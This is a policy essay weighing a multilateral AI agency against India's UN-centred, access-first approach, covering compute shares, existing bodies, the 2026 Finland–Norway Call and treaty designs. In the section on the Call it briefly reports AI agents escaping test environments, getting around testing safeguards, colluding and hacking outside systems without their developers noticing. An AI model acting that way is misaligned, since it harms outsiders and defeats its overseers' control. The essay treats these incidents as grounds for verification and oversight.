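# The case for a multilateral AI body: India, European states and their partners

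## What a multilateral AI body would do and what exists today

A multilateral AI body is a standing organisation of many states with a mandate on artificial intelligence (AI), whatever its powers. States already run similar organisations for aviation, public health and nuclear energy. The most often cited precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments now disagree about whether AI needs such a body. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a call to explore the idea. India was not among the first signatories, and its government argues for a process within the United Nations that would give developing countries access to AI.

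The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A few companies in a few countries build them. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports users in nearly 150 countries, while the United States and China largely control the underlying infrastructure. The government of Kenya or Bangladesh can regulate what a foreign company sells on its territory, but it usually has no say in how the company trained the model and no right to see the results of the company's pre-release tests. Governments that host the developers risk giving foreign rivals an advantage if they adopt strict rules that bind only their own companies.

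### Where the developers and the compute are

Most developers of advanced models are American, and most of the rest are Chinese. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025 and 62 from China. South Korea, Europe and the United Kingdom each have fewer than ten, and India does not appear. But "notable" models include any that set a record or became widely used, and many of those are well short of the frontier.

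The American lead is larger at the very top. In December 2026 Our World in Data ranked models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them, and the first seven all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, ranked first with about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a developer that publishes little about its training runs can be missing from the ranking. Dror Poleg added up the same database by country in August 2026 and found that the United States and China together accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute.

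Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, is easier to trace than models because it comes from physical chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch used customs records, which are unusually informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported from the same study that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a smaller share of computing power, because it depends more on weaker chips, partly as a result of US export controls.

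Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, largely because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately put the smuggled stock at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip), with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the compute in China. China's share is 11.5% when measured in electric power, since Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The 15% figure is Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025.

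Europe 2031, a scenario project, assumes in its *Compute Forecast* that Europe has about 5% of the world's compute. The project checked this assumption against announced data centres. In the same forecast, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and falls back to slightly above 5% by 2031, even as European capacity grows from around 2 gigawatts to almost 21. Europe accounts for about 25% of world economic output.

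India is harder to place, because the forecast includes it in a "rest of the world" group. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that India has at least five of the data centres needed for advanced AI development. Only 32 countries have any. The Indian government's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has brought in more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and rents them to startups and researchers for about 65 rupees an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If each Indian processor were equivalent to one H100, the programme would hold about 0.2% of that.

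This does not include India's private data centres, which are multiplying. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (2026) counts more than $300 billion in investment commitments in one year and projects that operating capacity will at least triple within three years. Rhodium also finds that Indian demand for the existing capacity is weak, so the new data centres will mainly serve foreign cloud companies. A country's share of compute can therefore overstate how much its government controls. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. ITU reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

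A rule that a few governments and perhaps a dozen companies accepted would cover nearly all frontier AI development. Negotiating it would involve far fewer parties than most treaties do. But if the United States or China stayed out, a multilateral body would have little to govern, however many other states joined.

### Five functions

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" compresses several jobs that states have elsewhere given to different organisations:

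- Assessing the science means establishing what researchers know about capabilities and risks, so that governments at least argue from the same facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this by reviewing published climate research, and governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.
- Setting standards means agreeing on what counts as safe or acceptable practice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts common standards for aircraft, crews and airports, and a state that departs from one has to notify it.
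- Verifying compliance means gathering evidence that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. A multilateral AI body with this power would be an inspection agency.
- Sharing incident reports means telling other states quickly when something has gone wrong. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may amount to an international emergency.
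- Spreading access means getting compute and skills to countries that lack them. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does the equivalent in medicine by pooling donors' money to buy vaccines for lower-income countries.

These jobs require very different things from the states that lead in AI. A scientific panel can work largely from published research, without inspections, as the IPCC does. Verification may require a company to open its data centres and records to foreign inspectors. Access mostly requires money and chips, which governments can provide without submitting to checks.

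Some of the functions also depend on others. Inspectors need a standard to inspect against, and a standard for dangerous capabilities needs a test that gives the same result in different laboratories. Incident reports are somewhat separate, though people tend to stop filing them if they expect punishment. A single organisation need not do all five. The IAEA carries out inspections, but it also publishes safety standards and helps poorer states with civilian uses of nuclear technology. Two governments that say they want something like the IAEA may therefore have different functions in mind, such as inspections or technical assistance.

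### Treaties, declarations and pledges

A body's powers also depend on the kind of agreement behind it. A treaty is legally binding, but its obligations take effect in stages. A government that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, and it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The full obligations apply only once it has ratified, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, and once enough other states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. The European Union, for example, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024. The European Parliament gave its approval in 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified the convention that May.

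In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments including those of the United States, China and India agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Declarations like this create no legal duty, so a signatory that does nothing afterwards breaks no law and risks at most embarrassment.

Voluntary pledges come from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for instance, a group of leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. A company can rewrite such a pledge, and governments cannot enforce it under international law. National law sometimes allows enforcement, for example where a consumer-protection agency treats a broken public promise as deception.

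The legal form of these instruments does not by itself determine their effect. An unratified treaty may change less than a declaration that legislators copy into statute. The OECD's definition of an AI system, part of a non-binding recommendation, went into the EU's AI Act with only small changes and now helps decide which companies have legal duties in the EU.

### The bodies already at work

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among the existing arrangements. It is meant to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democratic government and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty in its field (Council of Europe, 2026). Ten parties signed on the opening day in September 2024, including the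 United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and the EU. Eleven more have signed since, including Canada, Japan and Uruguay, but India and China have not.

The Dutch Treaty Database, a government register, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* as of 23 October 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. On those figures, it is not yet in force and binds nobody, although some websites state otherwise.

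The convention's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Under Article 3, it covers public authorities and the companies that act for them. For all other private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's main obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the obligations to private companies directly, Ukraine has opted for other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. The convention may therefore add little for companies that already comply with that law. Article 3 also leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The last exclusion matters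 most here because frontier models spend months in training before they are available for use. Of the five functions, the convention performs one, standard-setting. Parties must report to one another on what they have done, but the convention has no inspectors.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, does a wider range of work but with less legal force. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI sets out principles that governments undertake to promote. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate group of governments and combined its work with the OECD's in 2024. India belongs to GPAI but not to the OECD, and China belongs to neither. GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit. The OECD's account of that week, *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities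 at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), gives a fair picture of their joint work.

Much of the work is on standards. Besides the Recommendation, there is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a common questionnaire in which developers of advanced systems describe how they manage risk. Answering is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The OECD also monitors AI incidents, largely by collecting news reports. This contributes to incident sharing, but it misses incidents that the press does not cover, and no developer or state is required to report incidents to the OECD as governments must report outbreaks to the World Health Organization. On access, the two offer expertise and a catalogue of free tools for testing AI systems, for which they made an open call at the summit. Neither provides compute on any significant scale.

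A newer body, the UN's scientific panel on AI, is responsible for assessment and reports to a Global Dialogue among governments. China has been promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the body that works most closely with the models themselves. It brings together government institutes that study and test advanced AI. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the new name, which drops the word "safety", at a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a refocus on long-term priorities and named Britain as the network's coordinator. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore,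 the United Kingdom and the United States. India has an AI safety institute but is not a member, and neither is China.

The network's main product so far is its first guidance document, which members completed around their 2026 meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance, which is for third-party evaluators, people who test a model without working for its developer. Much of it is about making results comparable. Two institutes can test the same model and get different scores because one let it work for longer or scored the answers more strictly. A model can also look harmless if the testers did not try hard enough to draw out what it can do. The document gives recommendations on each of these points and on which logs to keep.

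Members have taken up several open questions in separate papers. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute asks how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and users, when most methods test only the model. If states ever agreed that a certain level of ability should trigger a duty, they would need a way to measure it that they all trusted, and the institutes are still working out how to produce one.

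The network performs two of the five functions, setting technical standards and contributing to the science. An inspection agency could use its work, but the network cannot require a developer to submit a model, and its members have not pooled their authority. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote afterwards that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. When the institutes test models before release, they generally do so by agreement with the developers, who can decline. The network, the OECD and the Council of Europe all lack the right to enter a data centre.

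## The case for an agency that sets standards and inspects

Supporters of an inspection agency want an international body to have the right to inspect AI development, or something close to it. Most make much the same argument. They say that AI built in one country can do serious harm in others, that companies and states racing each other cannot safely slow down alone, and that a promise to be careful is worth little if nobody outside can check it. Many governments accept the first claim but do not want the outside inspections that supporters call for on the basis of the last.

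### The argument

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can attack a hospital network in Nairobi from a data centre in California, so distance gives little protection. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, wrote in their September 2026 principles for leaders that "No country can manage the risks of AI on its own." The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration had already agreed that many AI risks are international by nature.

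Spam and card fraud also cross borders, but nobody has founded an international inspectorate for them. Victims bear the losses and police forces cooperate as best they can. The argument for an agency therefore depends on harm so large, or so hard to undo, that governments cannot wait until it happens to respond. This is why its supporters talk about catastrophe. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026). People who find such outcomes far-fetched will find the rest of the case much weaker.

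Suppose two competing developers are each deciding whether to spend three more months testing a new model. If both do, neither loses ground, but if only one does, it loses customers and perhaps its lead. Each therefore has a reason to release early, even if both would prefer that everyone tested longer. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of this on 16 September when he said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reported. States face the same problem when they regulate AI.

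The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all called for slower AI development in September, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, found the warnings extraordinary. He said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. But Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could each slow down without anyone's permission. Their statements are decent evidence of how they see the competition, but much weaker evidence that they would accept inspectors.

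What an agency needs to do depends on the kind of race developers are in. Some may be happy to be careful if they know their rivals are too. For them, reliable information is nearly enough, so an agency could change their behaviour by publishing trustworthy findings, without punishing anyone. Others would rather race even if their rivals held back, and to deter them, the expected loss from a breach has to exceed the expected gain. Suppose a developer gains G by secretly breaking a rule, inspectors catch the breach with probability p, and a developer that is caught loses the gain and incurs a penalty L. Cheating is profitable on average whenever (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than three times the gain. If they catch three in four, a penalty of just over a third of the gain is enough. Good inspection and strong penalties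 can partly substitute for each other, but a body with neither can only help developers who already want to comply.

Finally, supporters argue that somebody has to check what AI companies do. After the 2024 Seoul summit, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and then chair of The Elders, said in a statement from the group that voluntary agreements between companies and a few nations could not deal with AI's risks, and asked for binding global rules. Governments have continued to rely on such agreements. In September 2026, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, The Express Tribune reports. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*,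 2026).

The history of arms control gives this claim its best support. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped draft it, ran a huge secret programme for nearly two decades afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, though they have not prevented every violation. Syria joined in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again, but investigators established that it had, which gave other governments evidence to act on.

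### The September 2026 Call

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), that turned this argument into requests.

The leaders say in a single sentence that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems, but they name no company and give no dates. A test environment is a computer system, meant to be closed off, in which a developer sets an agent a task and watches what it does. Meer's *I asked ChatGPT whether humanity should regulate AI* summarises reporting by Matteo Wong in The Atlantic on models that left such environments and worked together on unauthorised hacking without their developers noticing. Reuters reported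 in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The incidents show that an agent can affect outsiders who never agreed to the test, and that a developer can miss what its own system is doing. They are not evidence that a visiting inspector would have noticed more. The public knows about these cases largely because companies disclosed them, which supports voluntary disclosure, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases have gone unreported.

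The Call first asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks. But only a law can make testing mandatory for every company. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and few of the non-EU signatories have anything comparable. An agent that escapes during testing does its damage before release, so a check just before release would be too late. To cover the incidents that prompted the Call, the rules would have to apply to models that a company is still developing or using only internally.

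The second request is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories say they do not want to widen the gap in who benefits from AI, but the access they describe is to knowledge about AI and its risks, and they promise no chips or computing time.

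The third request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" a body able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The request could have used a stronger verb in each case.

"Enable verification" could mean employing inspectors, or it could equally mean approving test methods and training evaluators while national institutes do the checking. Stubb's explanation fits the second reading better. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he spoke of international bodies that could set standards and monitor their verification, which sounds like supervising checks that others carry out.

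Under the power to convene, states might agree on a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to carry out a major cyberattack without human help. If a test showed that a new model had crossed the threshold, the tester would tell the institution, which would call a meeting. The states at the meeting would decide what to do next. The institution could not withhold a licence or order a company to stop training, and the Call mentions no penalties. By comparison, the IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. The Call would help developers and states that want reassurance about one another, but would do little about those determined to race.

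Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at launch. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The group is broader than the usual set of rich democracies and includes two of Africa's most influential governments. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore also make up half of the ten-member international network of government testing institutes, an obvious candidate if the signatories want to build on an existing mechanism.

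The list of signatories grew quickly at first. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the total at 26 countries by 25 September, still without the United States or China. The statement remains open to other leaders. Signing it requires little, since signatories commit only to exploring an institution.

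Guterres has asked for many of the same things. In his last address to the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the launch, he urged leaders to regulate AI, among other requests (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent and credible oversight. He suggested they start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. At the Security Council the next day, he also called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and urged states to use the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to build cooperation, Xinhua reports.

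Guterres's version overlaps with the Call on standards and verification, and it has a deadline, which the Call lacks. But he asked for a "framework", so states could assign the oversight to a new institution or to existing ones. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so the deadline falls to a successor who had not been chosen when he set it. He said in Barbados that he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI properly to keep control of its world.

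### Altman, Robinson, Üzümcü and A-Baki

Other prominent people have asked for a nuclear-style body or nuclear-style rules, but they have different things in mind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said during India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and that it should be able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026)). He did not mention inspectors in the reported remarks.

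Altman had once gone much further. *Governance of superintelligence*, a post he wrote with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on OpenAI's website in May 2023, described an international authority for projects above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. The New Delhi proposal still invokes the IAEA but leaves out most of that agency's powers. Altman's emphasis on speed is still sensible, because ICAO, the aviation organisation, takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, and several generations of frontier models can be released and replaced in that time.

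Robinson made her case again in September, this time with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs chemical weapons inspections. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

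The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to lead, may be a closer precedent for AI than the IAEA. Its inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants, many of them privately owned, whose products have both peaceful and military uses. Under a procedure called managed access, a plant can cover sensitive equipment during a visit if it shows the inspectors in some other way that it is following the rules. AI developers would almost certainly demand something similar to protect their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but no member did so in the first 25 years. Members of an AI agency might also leave such a power unused if requesting an inspection amounted to a public accusation.

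Robinson and Üzümcü signed a 2025 appeal for international "red lines", limits that no AI system or developer should cross, as CoinGeek reported. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes how such limits could be enforced in layers. A binding treaty would stop companies from moving to lenient countries. Each government would write the treaty into its own law, with a regulator, compulsory audits and penalties. An international technical body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, would carry out standardised checks for breaches across companies and countries.

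Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for Secretary-General, made the most sweeping demand. In mid-September she called for states to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She argued that the United States and China had to reach an agreement and that the Secretary-General had the authority to step in and help. She did not propose a particular body or say what powers one should have. Nuclear weapons rules would also be an odd template to copy literally. The main nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons and forbids them to everyone else who joins, and few developing countries would probably sign the equivalent for AI.

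Supporters also disagree about how fast AI should develop. The Elders write that the aim of cooperation is not to slow progress, and want the United States and China to open negotiations on common safety standards. Støre wants frontier development to move no faster than people can control it. A body that served the Elders' aim could mostly test models and publish standards, but one that served Støre's would sometimes have to tell a developer to wait. Nobody in this group has proposed how it would do that.

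### Three worked-out designs

Researchers have made more precise proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, compares four possible organisations, only one of which is an inspection agency. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, sets out a certification system backed by trade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about AI more capable than humans. The table compares Ho and colleagues' inspection agency with the other two designs.

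| | Members | Trigger | Powers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: governance organisation | States | Advanced models that pose risks across borders; no fixed number | Sets standards, helps states apply them, possibly monitors compliance | Left open; exclusion from trade or technology is one option |
| Trager and colleagues: certification | States that want certified status | A state's regulation falls below the minimum standard | Audits national regulators and certifies whole jurisdictions | Bans on imports that depend on AI; limits on chip exports |
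| Draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training runs above 10²² FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Tracks chips, checks their use, restricts some research | Trade restrictions first, then action to disable the offender's AI facilities |

Ho and colleagues' other three organisations would not inspect anyone. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts to a shared view of the risks and opportunities, roughly as the UN's scientific panel now does. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop advanced AI and spread its benefits to countries that lack it. An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers in one large programme, somewhat like CERN in particle physics, and give them compute and access to advanced models.

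The comparison is useful because it shows how each organisation might fail. The commission may have too little settled science to summarise, and governments may politicise what there is. The collaborative could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. The safety project might pull safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and those companies might refuse to share their models. The governance organisation's main difficulties are keeping its standards up to date and giving states a reason to join. In one page, the Call asks for the governance organisation in its third request and parts of the others in its second, but the signatories do not discuss whether these fit together.

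Unlike the other proposals, the draft treaty aims to stop frontier development. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. The ceiling is very low by current standards; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times as much compute. People could keep using existing AI applications, but developers could not train anything close to today's leading models until the parties agreed that it was safe.

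Compute limits alone would gradually stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what originally took 27 times as much computing. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This is probably its most intrusive part, since research is harder for governments to monitor than chips.

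The drafters concede that the agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They also concede that it would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course would. They consider all this worthwhile because they expect a race to superintelligence to end much worse. The design makes sense only for a reader who shares that expectation.

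### One developer under certification

Trager and colleagues propose something between a standards body and a treaty that halts development. Their central idea is that an international organisation would certify countries, while national regulators would deal with companies. They leave many details to negotiators, so the particulars in the example below are illustrative. Suppose Canada has joined and a Canadian company wants to train a frontier model.

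1. The company applies to the Canadian regulator for a licence before training starts. Canadian law requires this because the international standard tells certified countries to license large training runs.
2. The regulator reviews the company's security and its plans for testing, and then issues a licence with conditions.
3. The company trains the model. Independent evaluators test it and report to the regulator, which allows the release, delays it or asks for changes.
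4. Some time later, auditors from the international organisation arrive in Ottawa. They do not test the model. They read the law, look at the regulator's staffing and budget, and go through a sample of its files to see whether it enforces its own conditions.
5. Suppose they find that the regulator let the company release its model after a failed test. The organisation gives Canada a deadline to fix the problem.
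6. Canada misses the deadline and loses its certificate. Other members then stop importing Canadian goods and services that have AI in their supply chains, and they may also stop exporting advanced chips to Canada.
7. The company loses its foreign customers and its supply of new chips. So do its Canadian competitors, including those that followed every rule, and they all press the government to repair the regulator.

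Moving abroad would not help the company much, because a country without a certificate faces the same trade barriers and a country with one has to apply the same minimum rules. Leniency no longer attracts business under this design, so regulators have less reason to compete by loosening their rules.

The company also never has to give foreign inspectors access to its model, which should make the system easier for governments to accept. But this means the international auditors depend on what the national regulator knows and is willing to show them, and a regulator that wants to protect a national champion may not inspect it thoroughly.

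Aviation provides a fairly close precedent, and India has direct experience of it. ICAO audits how well states supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. After an ICAO audit found serious problems in India, the American aviation regulator made its own assessment and downgraded the country's safety rating in January 2014, which barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. The Indian government hired more inspectors, tightened its supervision and regained the rating in April 2015. The international organisation supplied the standard and some of the evidence, and the United States imposed the penalty by restricting access to its large market.

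Customs officers would find the ban harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft, because a car part designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other car part. Importers would probably have to declare which AI systems their suppliers used, and somebody would have to check those declarations. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services sold directly over the internet. The penalty also hurts a small exporting country much more than one with a huge home market, which matters a great deal because the leading developers are American and Chinese.

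### Lighter designs

Some proposals that cover only the most extreme risks would require much less institutional machinery. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. According to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, states would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on joint responses. The compact is explicitly proposed as a light framework in place of heavy regulation. It would be easier to negotiate than certification because states could join without opening their companies to foreign auditors, but members would have little way of knowing whether the others had applied the safeguards.

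The Elders have published a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons that includes arrangements for sharing the benefits of AI, as well as restraint in its most destabilising uses. Stricter designs tend to neglect benefit-sharing. The IAEA rests on a similar bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for technical help. The main inducement in Trager and colleagues' design is access to markets, which is worth most to countries that already export goods made with AI. A government with no frontier developer and few such exports would have very little to inspect, and it would want to know what it would get in return for accepting inspections.

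## The case India makes for a UN process centred on access

India, the world's most populous country, has no frontier AI developer, and its government puts the question of what India would get in return near the centre of its AI diplomacy. Its ministers argue that states should write the rules for AI at the United Nations, that developing countries first need the capacity to take part, and that every state should be free to build its own models. They have made this case mostly in speeches, so the details vary slightly with the audience.

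### What Indian ministers argued in 2026

Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, made India's case most fully on 7 July in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum. He said "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps that exist today" before the Global South could take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). He also insisted that the discussion belonged at the UN, which he called the foremost platform for building global consensus, as IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported.

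Capacity matters a great deal in a negotiation. Suppose states were discussing a capability threshold for cyberattacks. A country with trained evaluators, enough compute and access to the model could run the test itself and judge whether the threshold was in the right place. A country without them would have an equal vote, but would have to trust evidence from American, Chinese or European experts.

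India made its claim about national models in September. On the 22nd, a day after Finland and Norway launched their Call, the external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, warned that AI must not create new divides, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). Four days later he told the General Assembly, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) explains that he meant the freedom to decide which models to develop and how to use them, an idea usually called sovereign AI. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA* says India will also argue for the "primacy of Member States", meaning that governments, rather than companies or experts, should make the final decisions.

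Prime Minister Narendra Modi had spoken with a different emphasis at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, where he made four suggestions: build safety into AI systems from the start, develop common standards and testing frameworks, cooperate against deepfakes and fraud, and make sure the benefits reach the Global South. For the common standards, he pointed to civil aviation and shipping, where "the world has successfully created common global rules" (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit*, 2026).

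Aviation and shipping are demanding examples, because each has a UN agency with nearly universal membership that adopts detailed technical standards and audits how well governments apply them. India's aviation downgrade in 2014 followed one such audit. If Modi meant the comparison seriously, India would accept much stronger international rules for AI than anything now on the UN's agenda, provided nearly every state helped write them.

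Modi also asked that "democratic nations" have access to frontier models that help them protect critical computer systems. A government that relies on a US model for its cyber defence can lose it overnight because of a decision in Washington. Lawfare later reported that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. But Modi was asking for less than access for everyone, and many of the governments India spoke up for in Geneva would not qualify.

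The claims about sovereignty and common rules are harder to reconcile. If every nation may decide for itself which models to build, so may the United States and China, and either could cite Jaishankar's statement to refuse an inspection. India, which never joined the main nuclear treaty, is unlikely to want similarly unequal rules for AI. It may mean that countries should be free to build models for their own needs, as long as those models meet shared safety standards. Modi's aviation comparison fits that reading, since a country can run its own airline and still follow common rules. But no Indian minister has said what limits the right to build would have.

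### MANAV, the national guidelines and public compute

Modi presented his principles for AI at the New Delhi summit in February under the name MANAV, a Hindi word for "human". The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. Most governments could accept four of these without changing their policies. National sovereignty is the distinctive principle, and it gives control of models and data the same importance as ethics.

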